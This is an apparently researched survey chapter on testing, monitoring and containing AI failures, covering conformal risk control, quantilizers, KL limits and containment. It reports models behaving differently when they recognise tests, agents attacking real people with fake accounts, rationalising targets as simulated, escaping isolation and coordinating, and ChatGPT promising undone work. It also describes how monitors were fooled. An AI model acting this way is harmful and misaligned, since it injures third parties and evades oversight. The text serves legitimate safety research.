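If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the test will understate its failure rate in use. Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use, and also searched its reasoning for comments about being tested:

| | Real use | Deployment Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
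| Transcripts classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning mentions oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

GPT-5.2 apparently relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. By these measures, replayed conversations look much like real ones, which is a strong reason to use them. The last two rows count only what the model wrote in its reasoning, so they would miss any recognition it didn't write down.

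However, ordinary conversations rarely give a model the opportunity to do something disastrous, so testers still have to invent scenarios for that. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects that a scenario is testing its conduct, or worse if it thinks the people and systems in it are simulated and nobody would get hurt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has observed both.

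### When the target is real

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access. Its *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, which had its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

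Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated persona. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary so that the model can carry on. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, 25 times for each amount of added information. Another model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

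They also asked the model directly about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it continued the task instead of answering questions, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions.

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real made no measurable difference to how often it attacked. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, attacks fell sharply, to 3 of 25 runs, though that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 28%. A prohibition might work better in the user's own instructions, where a tester would normally put it, but the researchers didn't measure that.

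Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that a real person would be harmed. Opus 5.5 never did. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Still, a model's answers about right and wrong are evidently a poor guide to what it will do during a long task.

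Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. For example, in 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a simulation, although many human programmers keep such files. They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to the training data.

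To see whether the incident was a fluke, they put eight models through 100 invented scenarios, each two to five times:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
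| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real, though Anthropic has some evidence that part of it is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four other incidents, reports that biased reasoning has declined across Anthropic's released models, probably because of changes in training.

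GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 usually held back when an attack looked impractical and might not do so where one was easy. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate the risk, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave better when it takes them to be real. Its attacks were outside its instructions whether or not it thought the results were real.

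Bad behaviour in a test still matters when the model thought nothing was real, because models sometimes think this when it is false. Mythos 5 made this mistake in the original incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model took its situation to be simulated in 0.76% of internal real use. They recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence of a fault in the model's alignment.

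### Finding failures that nobody listed

Tests will miss some failures, so developers also search records of real use for them. The judge must recognise faults that nobody has described, as well as count known ones. In Deployment Simulation, an automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replayed answers. Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and that this was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They ran this check in hindsight, on one fairly common behaviour, so it provides little evidence of how well the audit finds rare ones.

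An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team takes this to rule out any new kind that occurs in more than about 0.003% of conversations, or around 20 in the sample. This assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs ten or more times. The bound doesn't cover any kind of misbehaviour that the audit can't recognise, however often it occurs.

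Users' reactions can provide another clue. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and decide whether ChatGPT was responsible. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro but described ambiguously what it should delete. ChatGPT wrote one that erased entire rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user complained of losing all their data. In another, ChatGPT kept promising for hours to deliver work that it was not doing.

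The judges did not need a list of faults to look for, and more capable judges found more of the real problems with fewer false alarms. But even with violations twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsens, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations if they made up one in ten. The method is also likely to miss failures that please the user, such as flattery, and it finds a problem only after someone has experienced it.

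A search can fail because it doesn't cover the right records. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and identified three incidents of unauthorised access, but it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident in those transcripts, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In all four, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic says its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

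## Guarantees built into how outputs are chosen

Besides testing how often a model fails, a developer can choose its outputs by a rule with a proven limit on failures, even if the model itself is unreliable. For example, software might withhold any answer whose uncertainty score is too high, or cap how much more often an agent takes an action than a trusted person would. The proofs are mostly short and sound, but whether the limits hold in practice depends on the proofs' assumptions about future questions, the trusted person or how the world works.

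### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets the uncertainty score at which a model should abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or passes the case to a person. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, use it as a gate between model and user that can release an answer, withhold it, have the model try again or escalate the case. For right and wrong answers, the method works like this:

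1. Collect n cases like those the model will meet in use, have the model answer them, and grade the answers.
2. Give each answer an uncertainty score that software can compute without knowing the right answer.
3. Choose a target a for the average loss, where the loss is 1 for releasing a wrong answer and 0 for anything else.
4. For each possible cutoff, add up the losses that the n cases would have caused if the gate had released only answers scoring below it. Take the highest cutoff for which (total loss + 1)/(n + 1) is at most a.
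5. In use, release an answer only if its score is below that cutoff.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next case. With 399 graded cases and a target of 5%, the total loss can be at most 19, so the cutoff is the score of the 20th least uncertain wrong answer.

To prove this, suppose a new answer is wrong but scores below the cutoff. Then at most 19 of the graded wrong answers score as low or lower, so the new answer is among the 20 least uncertain wrong answers across all 400 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new case is equally likely to be any of the 400, the chance of this is at most 20 in 400, or 5%.

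The guarantee from conformal risk control holds for any model and any quality of score, as long as future cases resemble the graded ones. A poor score only makes the model abstain more. The method isn't much use against very rare failures, because with n graded cases, a target failure rate below 1/(n + 1) makes the model abstain on everything. A target of one in a million would take at least 999,999 graded cases.

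Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, tried the method on Qwen3-8B, which had to solve mathematics problems within about 4,000 tokens. For the score, they took the negative log probability of each token in the written answer and averaged the highest tenth. Without abstention, the model gave wrong answers to 30.3% of the problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark. After calibration on problems from the same benchmark, with a target of 6.5%, this fell to 5.8%.

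The model answered only 16.6% of the problems correctly, so about a quarter of the answers it released were wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits wrong answers as a share of all problems asked. Users who think it limits the share of released answers that are wrong will trust those answers too much.

### How often a model must abstain

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies the stricter promise that the average loss among released answers is at most a. Let m be the model's average loss if it answers everything, M the largest possible loss on one question, and p the share of questions it answers. The answered questions contribute at most a × p to the average and the others at most M × (1 − p), so

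m ≤ a × p + M × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the smallest possible share of abstentions:

1 − p ≥ (m − a)/(M − a)

If a model is wrong 10% of the time, the target is 2% and the maximum loss is 1, it must abstain on at least 0.08/0.98 of questions, or about 8%. This minimum is enough only if the score identifies wrong answers perfectly. If the score carries no information, abstaining doesn't change the error rate among the remaining answers, and the model can meet the target only by never answering.

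Kotte tested six open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. These are some of the results for a target of 10%, averaged over five of the models:

| Task | Average loss without abstaining | Smallest possible share of abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data fields | 3.3% | 0% |
| Humanities exam questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news text | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Open factual questions | 80.4% | 78.2% |

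At targets of 20% or stricter, even the most successful of three statistical methods certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. In those 80, the loss on test questions never exceeded the target. When the experiment was repeated with other random splits of the data, the loss exceeded the target in one of 409 certified cases. The guarantee was therefore reliable when it was available, but most of the hard tasks couldn't be certified. Stronger models should do better, since the smallest share of abstentions falls as m falls.

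### When the questions change

To see what happens when future cases don't resemble the graded ones, Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with a target loss of 10%. The thresholds missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers. If the models had answered everything, their average loss on the new datasets would have been 40% to 84%, so meeting the target would have meant abstaining on at least 33% to 82% of questions. An adaptive method, which moves the threshold after each observed result, also missed the target on 14 transfers at every setting Kotte tried. When the data changed gradually, the adaptive method missed the target in only 1 of 25 cases, while a fixed threshold missed it in 15.

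Kotte also tried a monitor that continually tests the error rate and releases answers only while the evidence supports the rate being within the target. It never missed the target on the 16 transfers, because it withholds answers whenever it can't certify the target. On other data, where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of answers. But the monitor needs the correct result for every answer, including those it withholds, so a person or another system must keep grading them. Kotte proves that without this feedback, no method that ever releases an answer can guarantee the target under arbitrary change.

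Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, analyse a weaker promise that holds for any sequence of questions. Before each answer, software predicts an upper limit on its risk, and afterwards it learns the actual risk. If the actual risk was above the limit, the software makes its next limits more cautious, and otherwise it relaxes them slightly. After T answers, the share of limits that proved too low differs from the target a by at most

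(max(a, 1 − a) + γ)/(Tγ)

where γ sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 10%, a γ of 0.01 and 10,000 answers, the difference is at most 0.91 percentage points. Opoku and Banahene hoped to improve on this by giving more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, but they found no consistent gain.

This guarantee covers only the long-run average. With the same settings, more than 100 limits in a row could be too low before the software fully corrected itself. That may be acceptable for mistakes in a product catalogue, but not for irreversible harm.

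A system can also meet an error limit by answering almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method for certifying both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered. The method certified both in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it had exact information about how the mix of questions had changed, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the change. None of these certificates was wrong. The method could not certify a question-answering system carried over from SQuAD, a standard dataset, to news articles.

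### Quantilizers

Conformal methods limit errors that a grader can recognise, but in 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit harms that nobody has defined. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may choose one that scores well only because the scoring is wrong. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

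Let D(x) be the trusted probability of action x and Q(x) the quantilizer's. Actions outside the best fraction get a probability of zero. The others keep their relative probabilities, and dividing by q makes them add up to one. So for every action,

Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q

If c(x) is the cost of action x and is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(x)c(x)

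The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that no strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

Suppose the scores of people's plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one plan in 100,000 is disastrous but gets a top score because of a fault in the scoring:

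| Fraction q | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying people) | 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 100 |

An agent that always takes the top-scoring plan would cause the disaster every time. Most of the improvement in score comes from the first tenfold cut in q. Each further tenfold cut adds little to the score but still multiplies the upper bound on risk by ten.

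The guarantee assumes that the trusted distribution has a low expected cost. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that it also depends on scoring errors mainly overrating actions. Suppose half of people's plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. These cancel out on average, but the best-scoring tenth might all come from the costly half. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, the only method with a guarantee is copying the trusted distribution.

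Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scoring. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the fault in all three. For example, a one-legged robot that scored points for leaning forward fell over instead of hopping. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, one of which, a pinball game, was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers only approximated the ideal one, which may partly explain the weaker results.

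*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to decide how far a new model may depart from a safe one. It limits the ratio between the new model's probability for an action and the safe model's, much as 1/q does for a quantilizer. The method estimates the risk at each limit by reweighting the safe model's past results, starting with cautious limits and loosening them until the estimate, with a safety margin, reaches the user's target. In a test on designing biological molecules, moderate limits improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts on designs that could not work. The method needs a safe model to start from and an environment that stays the same.

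### Harm spread over many steps

Quantilizers are harder to use on tasks with many steps. Suppose a plant has three safety valves and explodes if all three are closed. Trusted operators close each valve 1% of the time, independently, so they cause an explosion one time in a million. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 that decides about each valve separately could close all three every time, if closing valves scores well. Each decision stays within its limit of 100 times the trusted probability, but the three factors of 100 multiply, making an explosion a million times more likely.

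If the quantilizer instead chooses among plans for all three valves at once, the chance of an explosion is at most one in 10,000. But over a long task, a limit on the whole plan leaves the agent little room to do better than people. If a 200-step plan can be at most ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, an agent that spreads this allowance evenly across the steps can make its preferred choice only about 1.2% likelier at each one.

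*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for many steps by assuming the unknown harm is a sum of separate penalties, one for each step. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that might waste a little money on each purchase, but wrong for the valves, where the harm comes entirely from the combination.

A language model's answer is also a sequence of steps. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing the risk that a model reproduces copyrighted text, sets a budget for how far the model can depart from a safe model over a whole answer. Each token uses an amount determined by the largest log ratio between the two models' probabilities at that point, and any unused budget carries over to later tokens. With a total budget of K, no answer can be more than exp(K) times as likely as under the safe model, or about 1,000 times if K is 6.9. This again assumes that the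 safe model hardly ever produces the unwanted text.

### Why a KL limit can fail

Developers already keep language models close to a starting model by penalising the KL divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. A limit on this average is weaker than a cap on every ratio. If the starting model does something dangerous once in a trillion times, a KL limit of 10 nats (units of natural logarithm) would let a trained model do it 38% of the time. Capping every ratio at exp(10), or about 22,000, would limit the trained model to doing it at most once in 45 million times.

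The starting model may also be the wrong model to stay close to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it only imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that no person would take, so it gives them some probability, which training for reward can then increase. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a 1% chance. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but of infinity from the person.

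Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every rule a computer could follow and halves a rule's initial weight for each extra bit in its description. One such rule is to act like the person being imitated until some event first happens, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event happens, the data fit this rule as well as they fit ordinary human behaviour. If describing the change in behaviour takes 40 extra bits, an agent can switch to the new behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 40 bits, or about 28 nats, however long it continues.

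More training data makes the imitator more accurate about familiar situations, but it hardly helps because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. This is similar to Arvan's example of a model that lies only after a certain date. His argument gave little reason to expect such a rule, whereas here training for reward favours it.

Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral play a teacher talking to a student. They trained the teacher to get replies that another program would rate as positive, and limited its KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the silence had begun, continuing it added very little to the divergence.

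In 85% of comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversation above that of the model trained with a 10-nat limit. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the trained model had probably moved more than 10 nats away from real people. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as frequent. Developers should therefore set the limit for a whole task, not for each token.

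This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can change completely within a small KL allowance, but the harm was mild and the model is old. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, and the experiment didn't test the theorem's claim that the highest-reward behaviour is usually simple to describe. A quantilizer whose trusted distribution is a learned imitation of a person has a similar weakness, because its guarantee is relative to the imitator's expected cost, which may be higher than the person's.

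### Pessimism and asking for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the person it imitates. Suppose one model gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then chooses A 60% of the time and B 10% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time.

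If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. An agent that stays within a KL limit of the imitator is then guaranteed to stay within the same limit of the person, and can never do anything the person would never do. In theory, the need for help also fades over time. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, and it would never act on its own where the plausible models disagree completely.

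Cohen and Hutter applied pessimism to planning in 2020. Their agent considers a set of plausible models of the world, picks the plan with the best worst-case result, and can hand control to a human mentor. If one of the models it started with is correct and the agent is pessimistic enough, it will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same idea to check an agent's actions one at a time. Their system keeps a set of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as data come in. For each proposed action, it multiplies every theory's probability by the chance of harm that the theory predicts. It finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's prediction as the upper limit on the risk. For example:

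| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the limit is 20%. The system would block the action if the highest acceptable risk were 1%, even though the most probable theory predicts a risk of only 0.1%.

Once the true theory has become the most probable one, the limit is valid. Any theory with a larger product but a lower probability than the true theory must predict a higher chance of harm, so the limit can't be below the true risk. In this example, the limit would be too low if theory C were true, because the system doesn't yet have enough data to favour C. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will become the most probable with enough independent observations from a fixed source, but their general theorem doesn't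 specify how many are needed. They also give a version for data that aren't independent.

Their proofs assume that the set of theories includes the true one from the start and that the system can compute the probabilities exactly. For realistic sets of theories, it could only approximate them. Someone must also supply data about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent might learn to create situations in which harm occurs but the system doesn't record it.

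### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, places methods like these in a broader programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the outcomes to avoid
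- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification. For an AI that controls a boiler, the world model might be equations for heat and pressure, and the specification might be that the pressure never exceeds a certain value. The verifier would then check the AI's control program against the equations.

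The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. A verifier might show that, according to the equations, the risk is at most one in a million. But if there is a 1% chance that the equations leave out something important, such as corrosion, the overall limit is only about 1%. The equations for a boiler are well known, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will react to an AI's advice, or of everything an agent with internet access might affect.

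Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, and that it can make cautious assumptions, such as that a metal part is weaker than it probably is. This is a good answer for machines with a narrow purpose, but it is less convincing for a general assistant. The designer has to know which effects matter, and a model that allowed for every possible human reaction would rule out most useful actions.

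The computation required is another difficulty, since proving that a large network has some property on all its inputs is far beyond current methods. A verifier can avoid needing such a proof by checking each proposed action separately, as Bengio and colleagues' system does, but it still has to work out the action's consequences.

Researchers have also proposed having an AI learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents learn a predictive model from experience, along with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites earlier work measuring the error of such simplified models, and methods that guarantee a new policy is a safe improvement on the old one. It presents the combination as a vision for the next generation of agents, not a finished system. Bengio and colleagues likewise wrote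 in 2024 that it was an open question whether the Guaranteed Safe AI programme was feasible.

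## Limiting what a bad output can do

Containment limits what a model's outputs can affect, so that the consequences stay within bounds whatever the model writes. Conformal thresholds, quantilizers and verifiers instead try to keep the model from choosing a harmful output. For example, a bank can refuse to pay out more than $100 for any one task, or an agent can run on a computer with no internet connection. Containment works just as well when the model is confidently wrong, unlike abstention, which needs a score of the model's uncertainty. The limit is usually ordinary software, which engineers can inspect and test far more thoroughly than the model.

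### Four factors in expected harm

The expected harm from a model's failures is roughly

expected harm = N × f × u × s

N is the number of actions the model takes, f is its failure rate, u is the chance that nothing stops a failure before it takes effect, and s is the average severity of the failures that take effect.

Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions and fail once in 100,000, which gives 100 failures. If safeguards stop 95% of them, five take effect. If people can undo four of those five, one lasting harm remains on average. If the failures are independent, there is a 37% chance of no lasting harm and a 26% chance of two or more.

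Because the factors multiply, a tenfold improvement in any of them cuts the expected harm tenfold, so the company can start with whichever is easiest to improve. Lowering the failure rate to one in a million would mean retraining the model and then, by the rule of three, running about three million trials without a failure to confirm it. Better backups might achieve the same reduction by raising the share of harms that people can undo from 80% to 98%, which lowers the share they can't undo from 20% to 2%. An engineer can check a backup by restoring it.

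The share of failures that a safeguard stops can be misleading if the failures differ in severity. Suppose 99 of 100 failures are trivial and one is disastrous, and a monitor catches 95% of the trivial ones but misses the disastrous one. It stops about 94% of all failures but prevents none of the serious harm. This could easily happen with a capable agent, because a long and skilful pursuit of the wrong result may be more damaging than a clumsy mistake and harder to recognise.

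### What each measure changes

Most containment measures leave the failure rate alone and reduce one of the other factors:

| Measure | What it does | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | give an agent only the access its task needs | severity |
| Isolation | keeps an agent away from other systems | severity |
| Approval of irreversible acts | makes a person confirm them first | chance that nothing stops a failure |
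| Spending and rate limits | cap what agents can spend or do in a given time | number of actions, severity |
| Backups | let people restore what an agent destroyed | severity |
| Staged release | gives a new model to a few users first | number of actions before a fault comes to light |
| Pause and rollback | stop a model or bring back an earlier version | number of actions after a fault comes to light |

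An agent that summarises documents needs to read files but not to delete them. If it has no permission to delete and cannot grant itself that permission, it cannot delete anything by mistake. In 2026 Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

Approval works only when there are few requests. Suppose that in the company's ten million actions, software flags 95% of the failures for a person to review, but also flags one acceptable action in 1,000. The reviewers then receive about 10,100 requests, of which 95 are real failures. After approving a hundred harmless requests in a row, a reviewer may well approve the next one without reading it. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions reduces the number of requests. A second model can also do most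 of the reviewing. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's coding tool, a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user.

Rate limits matter because nobody notices a fault immediately. The number of bad actions is at most

actions allowed per hour × hours until someone stops them

A faulty agent limited to 20 emails an hour can send at most 120 if its operator takes six hours to notice the fault. But a thousand copies with the same fault could send 120,000 in that time, so the operator also needs a cap on the total across all copies.

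A daily backup limits the loss from a deletion to about one day's work, as long as the agent can't access the backup too. It can't undo a leak, because people who have read a confidential document still know what it says.

With staged release, a company might give a new model 1% of the work at first, or 100,000 of the ten million actions. If the model fails on average once in 100,000 actions, there is a 37% chance that this stage passes without a failure. Staged release therefore exposes common faults more reliably than rare ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun releasing models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

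A pause needs someone to notice the problem and a control that works. OpenAI had both when it paused access to its long-running model. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its test impossible to solve, recognised this and tried to abort, and a misconfiguration in the testing software prevented it from stopping. The model then broke into outside systems, in the incident that Anthropic discovered only in August. Engineers should test a stop command as carefully as any other safeguard, including when the model itself issues it.

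### Handing over to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance is a more elaborate form of containment from control engineering. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a system has a main controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, and a backup that performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe. A simple monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the backup before the main controller can do anything irreversible.

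Take a warehouse robot with an AI planner and a simple controller that can only brake. The robot's motor cannot drive it faster than 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. Its stopping distance from top speed is

v²/(2a) = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres

The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, and the robot can travel at most 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 2.2 metres away, and otherwise lets the planner control the robot until the next check. If the distance is at least 2.2 metres at one check, it is at least 2 metres at the next, which is enough to stop. The robot can therefore never hit a stationary obstacle, however bad the planner's decisions are.

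The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, which makes the method attractive for AI. But it holds only if the sensor and brakes work, obstacles stay still and the planner can't interfere with the monitor. The rule also makes the robot overcautious, since it would stop 2.2 metres from a shelf even when moving slowly towards it. A rule that used the robot's current speed would stop it less often, but would be slightly harder to verify.

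Software agents are harder to handle this way because it is less clear what the simple controller should do. If an agent writes code on an isolated machine, the controller could halt the agent and restore the machine's last saved state. This works as long as all the agent's effects stay on the machine. No controller can restore the earlier state after the agent has sent an email or made a payment, so the monitor has to act before any such step. Runtime assurance then becomes much like a rule that a person must approve irreversible acts.

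Stopping can also be harmful. If an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, a sudden halt could leave doctors without either version. The simple controller would need to finish the move or reverse it, and engineers would also have to verify that it can. Huang's gate for the telephone company's agent is an easier case because its fallback is to refuse the action, which leaves the customer's line as it was.

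### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so that one can stop a failure that another misses. Suppose there are three layers and each misses one failure in 100. The chance that all three miss the same failure is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

If the layers are independent, this is 0.01³, or one in a million. If they all miss the same cases, the second and third probabilities are 1 and the result is one in 100, the same as for a single layer. Of the 100 failures in the earlier example, the expected number that get through is 0.0001 if the layers are independent and 1 if they all miss the same cases.

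When one cause defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A simple way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats every layer, and that the rest are independent. For these three layers, the chance that all of them miss is then

β × 0.01 + ((1 − β) × 0.01)³

| Share of misses with a common cause | Chance that all three layers miss |
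|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even a 1% share makes the combination about a hundred times worse than if the layers failed independently. At 10%, adding a fourth layer vulnerable to the same cause would change almost nothing. The developer would do better to look for a safeguard that works differently.

Layers can also fail together without any shared fault, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 90% of failures are easy to spot and each layer misses one in 1,000 of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 9.1% of them. Each layer still misses one failure in 100 overall. Even if the layers work separately on each case, all three miss the same failure about once in 13,000, roughly 75 times the rate for layers whose misses are statistically independent.

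Anthropic's cybersecurity tests provide a real example of a common cause. The testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake, which broke its isolation and made the instructions telling Claude it had no internet access false. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real. The same error therefore removed the outer barrier and probably weakened the model's own restraint. The company now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. Such an instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open by mistake.

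A model's reasoning can also be a common cause of failure, because a bad argument in it can mislead both the model and a monitor that reads it. After the incidents, Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught them. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents. But new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

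These tests used incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so they are only weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones. But they do show why it is useful to have at least one layer that doesn't depend on the model's explanations, such as a firewall that blocks all internet connections regardless of the model's reasoning about the target.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in products to measure the models' full abilities, which left isolation as the main barrier. The agents could not reach the internet directly, but their environment relied on a shared internal service. Previously unknown flaws in that one service let agents both get out and exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant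 them to work separately.

The messages let failures spread. An agent that found something useful could pass it on, so the others did not have to discover it themselves. Multiplying the number of agents by a fixed failure rate would therefore have underestimated the danger.

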